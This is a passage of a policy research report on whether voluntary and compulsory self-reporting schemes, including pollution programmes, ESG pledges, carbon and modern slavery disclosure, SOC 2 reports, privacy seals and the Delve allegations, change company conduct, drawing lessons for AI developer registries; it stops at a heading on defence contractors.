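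Selection could bias a direct comparison in either direction, since the programme might attract heavy polluters that wanted to learn from others or clean companies that found the codes cheap to follow. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used the fact that a company joins as a whole while its plants pollute separately. In their example, local pressure to clean up a New Jersey plant makes Dow Chemical more likely to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. But the pressure in New Jersey should not directly change what the Louisiana plant releases. Economists call such an outside influence an instrumental variable. If plants brought in this way become cleaner than similar plants outside the programme, the programme probably caused the difference.

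The final version of the study, published in 2013, followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership in the program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution, which gives more weight to more poisonous chemicals, by an average of 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

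The lack of a benefit is better established than the size of the harm. An earlier version of the study, with 2,735 plants, found no average change in pollution per employee. Only some of its calculations showed an increase in air pollution per employee, of 7–9%. In older work, King and Lenox also found no significant effect after allowing for fixed differences between companies.

The New Jersey argument also has a weakness. A company might use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana, making the programme look more effective than it was, or it might move its dirtiest production to Louisiana, making the programme look less effective.

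One possible reason membership increased pollution is that it protected companies from outside pressure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research suggesting that participation can reduce inspections, discourage boycotts and head off lobbying for stricter laws, all of which lower the cost of polluting. Members also shared a reputation, so if the public thinks better of every chemical company in the programme, each one benefits from the others' efforts and has less reason to pay for its own. Some companies may still behave well to keep the programme credible, and the earlier version did find a small group of plants that reduced their pollution because of the programme, but a much larger group increased theirs.

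The same could happen with an AI registry if buyers or regulators treated it as a reason to ask fewer questions. An empty entry would then do some harm, because the company would face less scrutiny than it would have without the registry.

### Can such programmes spread knowledge?

Coglianese and Nash take the case for voluntary programmes seriously. Managers know better than officials where their own company can cut pollution cheaply, and a programme can encourage them to look. Companies can also learn from one another. Some participants in the greenhouse gas registry told GAO that they had joined partly to share their experience. Governments can often start a programme without new legislation, and can use it for problems that no law covers yet.

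Nearly all the studies above would miss any benefit that non-members shared. Coglianese and Nash acknowledge that such spillovers are possible but consider them weak at best. Climate Wise also fits the argument poorly, because it offered much more advice than a bare registry does, yet researchers detected no lasting effect.

Morgenstern and colleagues suggest a reason for that. Energy costs money, so manufacturers had already looked for the easy savings. Toxic by-products had no price, and many companies had ignored them until the 1980s, which may be one reason why the estimates for 33/50 were higher. Weak security or poor testing at an AI developer may be more like toxic waste, because the developer doesn't get a monthly bill for it. Filling in a questionnaire might then lead developers to find cheap improvements they hadn't considered. This is speculative, but it makes a stronger case for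 AI registries than the results from the energy programmes do.

### Do they work under the threat of regulation?

The second defence is that companies do more when they expect a law. The history of 33/50 is consistent with this, and so are some programmes abroad. In 1995 German industry promised to cut its fuel consumption by up to 20%, without any government incentive or threat of regulation. By 2000 it had met most of its targets, five years early, but they had required little more than business as usual. Resources reports that the cement industry's fuel efficiency had improved at about the same annual rate over the previous two decades. Industry tightened the targets only when the government applied pressure.

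Voluntary programmes can suffer when regulators are too weak to make a threat. Mexican officials turned to a voluntary programme for leather tanneries because they could not enforce compulsory rules, and Coglianese and Nash report that the same weakness undermined the programme. Chile, which had a relatively strong environmental regulator, did better with negotiated agreements that included deadlines, monitoring and sanctions.

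The threat argument is therefore plausible, but it is a limited defence of self-reporting, because if companies improve in expectation of a law, much of the improvement is due to the expected law.

Even the better programmes had modest effects. In the case studies summarised in Resources, the effect of energy programmes on their members ranged from zero to 10%, and was typically closer to 5%. Programmes with stronger incentives did only slightly better per member. Danish agreements, for example, required companies to repay a tax rebate if they broke their promises. Stronger incentives made much more difference to how many companies joined.

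Participation matters because a programme's total effect is roughly its members' share of pollution multiplied by their average reduction. If members produce 20% of an industry's emissions and each cuts its own by 5%, the industry's total falls by 1%. Most of the American programmes reached much less than 20% of companies. The EPA's flagship scheme, Performance Track, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible sites. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes can be at most a "modest supplement" to regulation, and that they work best when the government pays to verify members' claims.

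Low participation should be less of a problem for a registry of frontier AI developers, because there are so few that a handful of entries could cover most of the field. The registry's value would then depend almost entirely on how much it changed each developer's practices.

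## Do ESG pledges change conduct, and does compulsory disclosure do better?

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) pledges resemble AI registries more closely than the pollution programmes do, because most commit a company to principles and procedures rather than to a numerical emissions target. Companies often gain from signing, but their conduct has usually changed little. Laws that require companies to publish a standard carbon figure have a better record, with estimated emissions cuts of 7–16%. Compulsion can't fully explain the difference, because compulsory statements on modern slavery seem to have achieved much less.

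### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins when its chief executive signs a letter, and then files a yearly progress report that nobody at the Compact verifies. Until 2009 the Compact removed companies after four years without a report, and since then it has removed them after two. The scheme's leaders kept entry easy, hoping that companies with serious problems would join and learn from better ones.

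To see whether they did, Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed 2,950 publicly traded American companies from 2000 to 2010. Only 42 were members. They used analysts' ratings, which count a company's "strengths" and "concerns" separately. Strengths include a recycling programme or a written human rights policy, while concerns include hazardous waste, heavy emissions and a major labour scandal in the supply chain. Berliner and Prakash treated strengths as cheap to acquire and concerns as expensive to fix. They cite earlier research in which the environmental concerns tracked companies' past and future pollution, while the strengths did not.

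Companies that joined already had more strengths and more concerns than those that didn't. After joining, their strengths rose by about 1.5 standard deviations relative to non-members (a standard deviation measures how widely companies differ), and their concerns rose by about 0.7. When Berliner and Prakash compared members only with companies of similar size and profits, both estimates shrank by about a third but remained clearly above zero. Members had acquired more policies and more problems, which is consistent with decoupling.

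Analysts may simply have looked harder at companies that had joined the Compact. Berliner and Prakash tested this with a model that separates companies with a clean record from companies that nobody had examined closely. They found that analysts scrutinized members' strengths more closely, but not their concerns. The model could not remove fixed differences between companies, though, and a company that expects a scandal has a good reason to join beforehand. The study also used membership among other companies in the same industry to isolate the Compact's effect, but growing criticism of an industry might increase both membership and concerns. The study found no sign of improvement where improvement was expensive, but its evidence from 42 companies is too weak to conclude that joining made them worse.

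Other evidence is more favourable to the Compact. Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's *The effectiveness of United Nations Global Compact (UNGC) participation* (2020) summarises research in which private firms had significantly fewer negative incidents after signing. A university thesis, *United Nations Global Compact*, found that companies improved modestly after joining, especially on human rights and labour, but that non-members improved faster.

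### Fund managers who promise to invest responsibly

Large investors founded the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) in 2006 with UN support. Fund managers who sign the principles commit to considering ESG issues when they choose shares. By the end of 2021, nearly 4,000 signatories managed over $120 trillion. Signatories report each year on what they do, and researchers can compare those reports with official filings of the managers' shareholdings.

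*Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG* (Kim and Yoon, 2021) examined American mutual funds that choose shares instead of tracking an index. In their draft, signing the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) increased the flow of clients' money into a fund by 4.9% a quarter for the next six quarters. The funds' ESG scores did not improve under any of three rating companies' methods. Managers did not switch to better-rated shares, and the companies they already held did not improve. Only funds that choose shares by computer model showed a small improvement. The PRI set minimum requirements in 2018 and announced its first removals in 2020, so it removed no signatories during the years that Kim and Yoon studied.

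*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) compared institutional investors around the world. Outside the United States, signatories' portfolio scores were about 13% of a standard deviation better than non-signatories', and signatories raised their scores by about 14% of a standard deviation after joining. Both differences are small. The first would be 1.3 points on an exam where marks have a standard deviation of ten points. American signatories did no better than American investors who had never signed, and did not improve after joining.

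Managers' claims on the PRI's form that they used ESG methods were also more reliable outside the US. There, signatories that reported applying ESG methods to all their shareholdings scored 17% of a standard deviation above non-signatories. In the US, the same answer did not predict scores. American signatories that reported using no ESG methods scored 26% of a standard deviation below investors that had never signed, so a client could learn more from that answer than from an American manager's claim to use ESG methods throughout.

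Since all these managers had signed the same principles, something other than the principles must explain much of the difference. Gibson Brandon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Signing brought American managers more of their clients' money but did not do so for managers elsewhere, so more Americans may have signed for commercial reasons. Responsible investing was also less established in the US. And American managers were unsure whether their legal duties to clients allowed them to consider ESG issues. In Britain, the Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law, settled that question in 2013, and British signatories then improved relative to non-signatories there. One legal change in one country is weak evidence, but it suggests that a pledge can have more effect once the law clearly permits what signatories promise.

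ESG scores are a rough measure of responsible investing, because a manager might buy a badly rated company in order to press it to improve, which would lower the portfolio's score. Gibson Brandon and colleagues found that American signatories reported less of such pressure than others did, and that those who reported it did not have better scores in later years. Kim and Yoon note that they could not observe private conversations between funds and companies.

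### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had reported emissions targets for 2020 to CDP, a non-profit that collects climate disclosures. Nearly a third never reported whether they had met their targets, although a dated target should be harder to fudge than a principle because the company has either met it or missed it by that date.

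| Where the company was based | Met its target | Missed it | Reported no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with compulsory environmental disclosure | 425 (57%) | 69 (9%) | 256 (34%) |
| Other countries | 208 (71%) | 19 (7%) | 64 (22%) |
| All | 633 (61%) | 88 (8%) | 320 (31%) |

Some of the 320 had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year. But for targets on total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from each company's own figures, and 63% of those companies would have missed. If that share held for all 320, about 290 companies in all missed their targets, more than three times the number that reported missing them. Meeting a target also doesn't prove that the target made a difference, because the pandemic cut economic activity in 2020 and some companies may have met theirs by luck.

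Jiang and colleagues found that missing a target had no significant effect on companies' share prices, media sentiment, ESG ratings or shareholder proposals. Yet the same companies had received better ratings and more favorable media coverage when they announced the targets. In the model of the decision to list, this corresponds to a positive value of listing and an expected penalty close to zero.

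One reason is that hardly anybody noticed the failures. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets. The media covered 3 of the 88 failures, and each of those companies had already admitted the failure in its sustainability report. Headlines mentioned two of the three, at Kraft Heinz and FedEx. Their shares underperformed by about 6% and 4% over the following days, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. With only two cases, other news could explain the underperformance. If the headlines did cause it, investors penalized companies that had admitted their failures but not those that let their targets disappear without reporting the outcome.

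Surprisingly, targets vanished more often in countries with compulsory disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there face more pressure to succeed, which makes quietly dropping a target more attractive than missing it. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may have claimed success on weaker evidence. Either way, a duty to disclose emissions did not ensure that companies reported what happened to their targets. STAR leaves expired entries online, which would at least make some disappearances visible.

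### Net zero pledges

Targets for 2050 have spread even faster. In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) studied 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emitting industries. The number with a long-term net zero pledge rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. They compared changes at companies that had pledged with changes at companies of similar size, emissions and climate management that had not yet done so.

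Emissions appeared to fall a little in the two or three years after a pledge, compared with the matched companies, but the margin of error always included zero. They appeared to fall more in a smaller set of companies that were measured more carefully, but there were too few of these companies to match, so that comparison is weaker.

Management practices are closer to what an AI registry records, and here the results were mixed. Companies that pledged did not pull ahead on basic practices, because others were catching up. They did improve on more demanding ones, especially strategic planning. But for the large group that pledged in 2021, the improvement began the year before the announcement. These companies may have been preparing to make a pledge they could defend, in which case the pledge contributed to the improvement. Or they may have been improving anyway and pledged once the improvement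 was under way. Companies with better climate management were more likely to pledge, which fits the second explanation, but Dietz and Hastreiter's data can't rule out the first.

### Modern slavery statements

Britain and Australia have made self-reporting compulsory without requiring anyone to verify the reports. The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 covers companies with a turnover above £36 million (Ethical Trading Initiative, *ETI welcomes Modern Slavery Act 2015 Committee's report*). Each year they must publish a statement of what they have done about slavery and trafficking in their business and supply chains. The government runs a public registry of these statements, but uploading to it is still voluntary, according to Linklaters' *UK government responds to House of Lords Select Committee report*.

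An official review estimated that over a third of eligible companies did not comply with the UK Modern Slavery Act's reporting duty, and attributed weak statements partly to the lack of penalties (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act*). A House of Lords committee later found that the statements were inconsistent because the law does not prescribe their content (summarised in techUK's *House of Lords Committee publishes inquiry findings*). LexBlog reported that the government promised in October 2025 to review the reporting rules and penalties.

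Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 created an official online register, which held 6,333 compulsory and 830 voluntary statements by 2023, according to Mallesons' *Australia's Modern Slavery Act review*. Professor John McMillan, who reviewed the Act's first three years for the government, found "no hard evidence" of meaningful change for people living in modern slavery, according to Mondaq's *Breaking chains*. Across thousands of pages of statements, he found only a handful of cases in which a company had detected an incident or helped a victim. Global Compliance News reports that the review described a "tick the box" mentality, but also a real change in business culture, with most companies taking the Act seriously.

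The review had no comparison group of exempt companies, so it did not measure the Act's effect. The number of incidents in the statements is also hard to interpret. A company that searches its suppliers thoroughly will find more abuse than one that doesn't look, and if it reports what it finds, its statement will look worse than its rivals'. The small number of cases therefore partly reflects what companies were willing to admit. Even so, if thousands of statements had prompted many serious searches, more cases should have emerged.

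The Australian government has decided that reporting is not enough. In July 2026 it announced a criminal offence for companies with revenue above A$100 million that fail to prevent modern slavery in their supply chains (Kelly, 2026, *"Red tape": Modern Slavery Act overhaul worries industry*). It also plans civil penalties for companies that breach their existing reporting duties. The decision may reflect trade politics as well as the review, because it followed an American tariff threat (BSS, 2026, *Australia to toughen modern slavery penalty after US tariff threat*). Consultation on the offence had opened by late August (Carolino, 2026, *Consultation opens for planned criminal offence for 'failure to prevent' modern slavery*).

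A company will have a defence if it took reasonable steps to prevent the abuse. The Business Council of Australia objects that criminal penalties would put paperwork ahead of fixing the problem. It has a point, since such a defence rewards good records. But a court can check whether the recorded steps were real, which nobody does for statements on the register.

### The UK carbon mandate

From October 2013, listed British companies had to state in their annual reports the greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they bought, and relate the figure to some measure of activity, such as sales. The law did not require any company to emit less, but it put the figure in a document that the board approves and the auditor reviews, and careless directors could be fined.

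*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect without relying on those annual reports. Large industrial sites in Europe, such as power stations and steelworks, already had to report verified emissions under the EU's carbon market. The researchers traced each site to its ultimate owner and added up each company's emissions for every year from 2009 to 2018. They then compared listed British companies with listed companies in other western European countries. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, and their emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10% on the same comparison. Their profit margins did not change significantly.

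Verifiers checked the sites in the same way before and after 2013, so better or more flattering reporting can't explain the fall. In *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, Jouvenot and Krueger (2019) studied the same law and estimated a cut of about 16%. But they used commercial estimates and figures that companies had volunteered to CDP, and a company can appear to reduce its emissions by changing how it counts them. The 8% estimate is therefore more reliable, though other changes at the time could have affected it. For example, the EU's carbon market entered a new trading period in 2013, although Downar and colleagues believe this affected British and other companies alike.

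British electricity was also getting cleaner because power producers paid extra carbon charges. That would have reduced the emissions attributed to every British company that bought electricity, so Downar and colleagues counted only what companies' own sites released. But a factory that shuts its own generator and buys power instead looks cleaner by this measure, even if the power station emits just as much on its behalf. The researchers also had no data on sites outside Europe, where companies might have moved production. And the same law introduced other reporting duties, including wider environmental ones, which may have contributed to the fall in emissions.

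The improvements were probably cheap. The median company in the sample emitted about a million tonnes a year, and Downar and colleagues calculate that cutting a tenth of that would cost €10 million even at a very high price of €100 a tonne. Companies with few sites, in one industry and mostly in Britain, cut their emissions more than companies that were more spread out, perhaps because they could find savings more easily. A disclosure law might do much less to improve a practice that takes a large share of a company's budget, and strong security for model weights could be such a practice.

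### The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

Since 2010 the US has required sites that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to report to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the figures in an accessible form. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, Yang, Muller and Liang used a difference-in-differences design and found that power plants under the rule reduced their emission rates by 7% relative to other plants. The effect was stronger for plants owned by publicly traded companies, which suggests that shareholders, or managers' worries about them, contributed.

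Some of the reduction came from owners with plants on both sides of the reporting threshold, who shifted emissions to plants that did not have to report. Suppose an owner has a large plant that emits 100,000 tonnes and a small one that emits 20,000. By running the small plant more, the owner might cut the large plant's emissions to 95,000 tonnes and raise the small plant's to 24,000. The public figures would show a 5% cut, but the owner's total would fall by less than 1%. The 7% result therefore doesn't measure how much these owners reduced their total emissions.

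Comparing large plants with small ones has another weakness. Natural gas became cheap in the US in those years, and many power companies switched to it from coal. If large plants had more coal to replace, their emission rates would have fallen faster even without the rule.

AI registries will have thresholds too, whether in computing power, number of users or type of product. A developer could respond by moving risky work to a system that falls just outside them.

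### Compulsion, comparability or public access?

The emissions of each British site were already in a public European register, where anyone willing to do the work could have added them up, so new public access can't explain the British result. Similarly, since the Dodd-Frank Act, American mining companies have had to include safety citations and accidents in their annual reports, although a government agency was already publishing this information. Downar and colleagues cite research that found the mines of affected companies became safer. Putting existing information where investors would see it seems to have mattered more than releasing new information.

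Disclosing emissions for the first time can't fully explain the cuts either, because more than two-thirds of the British companies in the sample had already reported voluntarily to CDP. Downar and colleagues cite a study by Grewal of companies that were already reporting voluntarily. After 2013, those covered by the British law cut their emissions more than those that weren't, and the heaviest emitters responded most. The law moved these companies' figures into the annual report, where the board was responsible for them and investors could compare them with those of every listed rival.

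That makes comparability the most plausible explanation, and Jouvenot and Krueger also found evidence for it. They add that companies may have expected high emissions to become more expensive. But compulsion helps produce comparability, because the worst companies can't opt out of reporting. Downar and colleagues suggest that the British law forced the full disclosure, or "unravelling", that voluntary reporting had not produced.

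Compulsory disclosure appears to be much less effective when readers can't compare what companies disclose. British companies had to publish both a carbon figure and a modern slavery statement, but the statement had no prescribed content, so readers couldn't use it to rank companies. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two outcomes weren't equally measurable. Researchers had emissions records precise enough to detect a change of 8%, but probably nobody would know if the slavery statements had reduced forced labour by the same amount. No study has varied compulsion, comparability and prominence separately.

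Carbon emissions are also unusually easy to compare. They are a physical quantity with agreed rules about what to count, and different gases convert into a single total. Downar and colleagues contrast them with labour practices, which have no accepted measure. Most questions on the STAR for AI form concern things more like labour practices. A developer can truthfully answer yes whether its policy review was thorough or cursory, so a law that made every developer answer would give investors and customers little to compare.

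## Do SOC 2 reports and trust seals show better security?

Many business buyers ask for a SOC 2 report as well as a completed questionnaire from the supplier. In the report, an accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's security controls after examining evidence. SOC 2 is therefore an outside attestation rather than a self-attestation, and a careful report is better evidence than the supplier's own answers. But the supplier pays the accountant, a conflict of interest common to most auditing, and decides which systems the report covers. Badges that involve less scrutiny can mislead buyers. In the one case described below where a researcher tested websites directly, those with a well-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

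### How an accountant reaches an opinion

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC reports in 2011. A company describes the system it wants examined and lists the controls that protect it. Its managers then sign an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls meet the AICPA's trust services criteria. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria* explains that an accountant judges the controls against the same criteria.

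The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data correctly), confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. The criteria set goals, and each company chooses how to meet them. One company might restrict access to its systems with physical security keys, while another uses passwords and codes sent by phone. The AICPA suggests "points of focus" under each criterion, but a company does not need a control for every one, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. The company and its accountant judge whether the controls meet the criterion overall, so two companies with clean reports may differ a good deal in security.

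In a Type I examination, the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date, so a company that wrote its procedures last week could pass. In a Type II examination, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

For controls that staff apply many times, the accountant checks a sample. Suppose 200 people left a company during the period and the company forgot to close ten of their accounts. An accountant who checks 25 of the 200 at random has about a one-in-four chance of missing all ten. If the sample includes any of the ten, the accountant records an exception. A few exceptions don't necessarily lead to a qualified opinion, because other controls may still meet the criterion. If they don't, the accountant gives a qualified opinion, stating where the company fell short.

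The value of the opinion also depends on how the accountant tests. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's *Journal of Accountancy*, warns that a rushed examiner may rely too heavily on inquiry, which means asking the client's staff and taking their word. A report that relies too heavily on inquiry is not much more than a self-attestation with an accountant's signature.

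Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of report a company has. The AICPA restricts full SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the system and service, and companies usually share them privately with customers. The public sees a badge or a sentence on a website, without what the accountant examined or any exceptions the accountant found.

### A clean opinion that leaves out the model weights

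Imagine an AI developer that sells access to its models over the internet. Before its SOC 2 examination, it draws the boundary like this:

| System | What a thief could take | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that answer customers' requests | Customers' prompts and files | Yes |
| Accounts and billing | Names and payment records | Yes |
| Research cluster | Weights of every model, including unreleased ones | No |

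Over six months, the accountant tests the controls on the first two systems, finds one minor exception and gives a clean opinion. Meanwhile, 300 researchers can copy files from the research cluster, nobody reviews the access logs, and somebody steals the weights of an unreleased model.

The accountant made no mistake. Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* explains that an opinion covers only the controls in scope and the stated period. The report may have served customers well, since most wanted to know whether their own data was safe, but it didn't help anyone worried about a dangerous model getting into the wrong hands. The badge didn't show that the research cluster had been left out, though a customer who read the system description closely might have noticed.

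In October 2026, the AICPA proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria that adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, training data poisoning and related subjects (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). If the AICPA adopts the draft, it will apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027. In November, the AICPA also proposed changes to the criteria for describing the system (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Even with better criteria for AI, an examination would not cover a research cluster that the developer left out of scope.

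The AICPA has also partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, to offer a separate certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). This at least makes the AI system the subject of the examination.

### Why breach rates are hard to interpret

The natural test of a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is whether companies that have one suffer fewer breaches. But a simple comparison could make those companies look more or less secure than they are.

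If companies with a SOC 2 report had fewer breaches, this might be a selection effect, since a company that can afford an accountant can probably also afford a security team. If they had more breaches, SOC 2 might still be useful, because companies that sell to large businesses hold more data worth stealing, and a company that monitors its systems properly will discover intrusions that a careless one would miss.

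A difference-in-differences study could use companies that got their first report a few years later as the comparison group. The result could still be misleading, because winning a first big customer often leads a start-up to commission a SOC 2 report and hire a security chief in the same year. The researcher would want to separate the effects of the two, and would also need to know whether each breach came through a system the report covered. With SOC 2, that information is usually in a confidential document.

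The two cases below bear on whether a buyer can trust the badge. Neither isolates the effect of SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 on breaches.

### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe issued the best-known of the privacy seals that websites began to display in the late 1990s. It charged sites for the seal and relied mainly on their own assessments of their practices, so its scheme was more like a self-attestation registry than like SOC 2. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, asked whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it.

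Edelman used data on how websites behaved, collected by SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its automated system entered a fresh email address into each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that arrived there. It also installed the sites' programs on isolated virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman matched the results with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter rival, BBBOnLine, for about half a million of the most popular sites.

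| Group of sites | Passed | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the sites that passed and 0.38% of those that failed, so seeing the seal should have made a visitor more suspicious. The pattern held after Edelman controlled for popularity and type of web address. It also held among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail in more ways.

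One objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe did not forbid. For example, a site could send people hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. Edelman replied that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct and didn't know the rules behind it. That seems a fair criticism of the seal, but a site could still fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking its promises to TRUSTe.

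TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of Edelman's study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first, but it didn't say how many of the changes were to practices and how many only to the wording of a policy. TRUSTe and Edelman could both be right if, for example, 8% of applicants would have failed SiteAdvisor's tests before certification and TRUSTe's process cut that to 5.4%. Certified sites would then have improved but still been worse than other sites. Edelman's study is strong evidence that untrustworthy sites sought out the seal, but he had no measurements from before certification, so it is weak evidence about whether getting the seal changed them.

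TRUSTe's enforcement looked weak. By Edelman's account, it had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after users complained, but New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold 7.2 million people's details in breach of its own privacy policy.

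TRUSTe's membership also seems to have got worse as it grew. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed the later tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and less reputable sites then paid to use it. He had to judge earlier members by how they behaved years later, so the trend is less certain than the main result.

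BBBOnLine did better, perhaps because it examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Three of its 287 members failed, compared with about seven expected at the failure rate of other sites, but the difference is too small to rule out chance. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and eventually closed its privacy seal to new applicants. Its separate reliability seal had some 50,000 members and examined each less closely, and Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy. A registry operator that wants thousands of entries may face the same choice between having more members and examining each one closely.

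### The Delve allegations

SOC 2 should avoid TRUSTe's problem because an accountant has to see evidence. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations. It is not an accounting firm, so outside auditors have to examine its customers and sign the reports. In 2026 a former Delve customer alleged that hundreds of reports had not been checked against evidence.

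In *Delve*, a Delve customer writing anonymously as DeepDelver (2026) alleged that Delve gave companies fabricated evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. The customer also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, and that audit firms signed them without real checks. According to the post, Delve published a web page listing the security measures of the customer's company before the company had done any work, and some of those measures never existed.

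The best evidence came from draft reports linked in a Delve spreadsheet that had been publicly accessible. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them and found the same sentence about security software in 493. The test results are harder to explain than the shared wording about controls, which might be innocent because many small companies use the same tools. All 259 Type II drafts stated that nobody could test the control for deleting a departing customer's data because no customer had left, and that there had been no significant changes among key staff. They also all stated that cyber insurance was not tested because there had been no cyber incidents, though an auditor could have checked for insurance by reading the policy. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its system.

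The documents, if genuine, are strong evidence that Delve generated test results from a template. They do not show what each auditor did before signing a final report, or how many of the companies had poor security. The claims about fabricated evidence depend more on screenshots and on the accounts of DeepDelver and other customers.

Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, replied publicly in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He apologized, writing that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". It was removing some audit firms, offering customers free repeat audits, and stopping any automation that touched the auditors' work. But he called the posts a mixture of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data out of context. He said that policy templates were standard in the industry and that an attacker had bought Delve's product under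 false pretences to steal its data. Such a theft would explain how the documents got out, but not why 259 companies had the same test results.

Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory (The Tech, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026). Several customers, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to rivals (Inc., *The Delve Scandal*). These reactions show a loss of confidence, but the fraud allegations remain unproven.

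DeepDelver reports that quite a few large companies never looked at the SOC 2 report when buying and simply ticked a box. Other buyers asked to see the latest risk assessment or the results of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. DeepDelver's own company had never had such a test, and it lost several deals while it tried to do the missing work. By this account, the SOC 2 examination had not led the company to improve its security, but customers who asked for more evidence had made it try.

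Accountants had worried about template reports before the Delve story broke. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said in a February 2026 Journal of Accountancy article that if you compared any five reports from some firms, they would be "all exactly the same". Compliance software makers reply that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible. Collecting evidence automatically can save accountants from sorting through screenshots, and may produce better evidence.

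The AICPA's main safeguard is peer review, in which other accountants inspect a firm's work once every three years (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025). In May 2026 it warned reviewers that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see signs of risk, such as implausibly short timelines, they may now check about five files for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests (Journal of Accountancy, *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*).

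A customer who receives one confidential SOC 2 report can't compare it with other companies' reports. A public registry has an advantage here because anyone can search its entries for identical answers.

### What a small company gains by preparing

A start-up with 15 employees may have no list of who can reach its customer database. Former staff may still have working passwords, and the company may never have tried to restore a backup. To pass a properly conducted Type II examination, it has to assign these jobs to someone, do them for months and keep the records. That is harder to fake than a yes on a form, provided the accountant asks for the records. The exceptions an accountant finds can help too. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that companies that care about security treat findings as "an opportunity to improve controls".

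Even DeepDelver's story gives some support for this. DeepDelver complained that each employee spent about two hours on Delve's tasks, including half an hour securing a laptop and taking screenshots to prove it. So a process DeepDelver considers a sham still led people to secure their laptops. However, these measures take little effort, and some laptops still lacked disk encryption afterwards.

The same company adopted Delve's standard policies knowing they were inaccurate, rather than spend a week rewriting them to match what it did. An accountant who compared the policies with the company's systems would have forced it to correct one or the other.

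SOC 2 examinations probably help most at companies that start with very little security. A frontier developer with a security department has most likely already dealt with old passwords and backups. An examination could improve the security of its model weights only if it included the research cluster, and customers who care mainly about their own data have little reason to insist on that.

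## How accurate are security self-attestations made to governments?

Governments often accept a company's word that its systems are secure. Many of the claims that were later checked turned out to be wrong or out of date. The overall error rate is unknown because many checks began with a complaint or suspicion. American defence contractors provide the fullest record because they have to summarise their security in a single number and sign for it.

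### How a contractor scores itself

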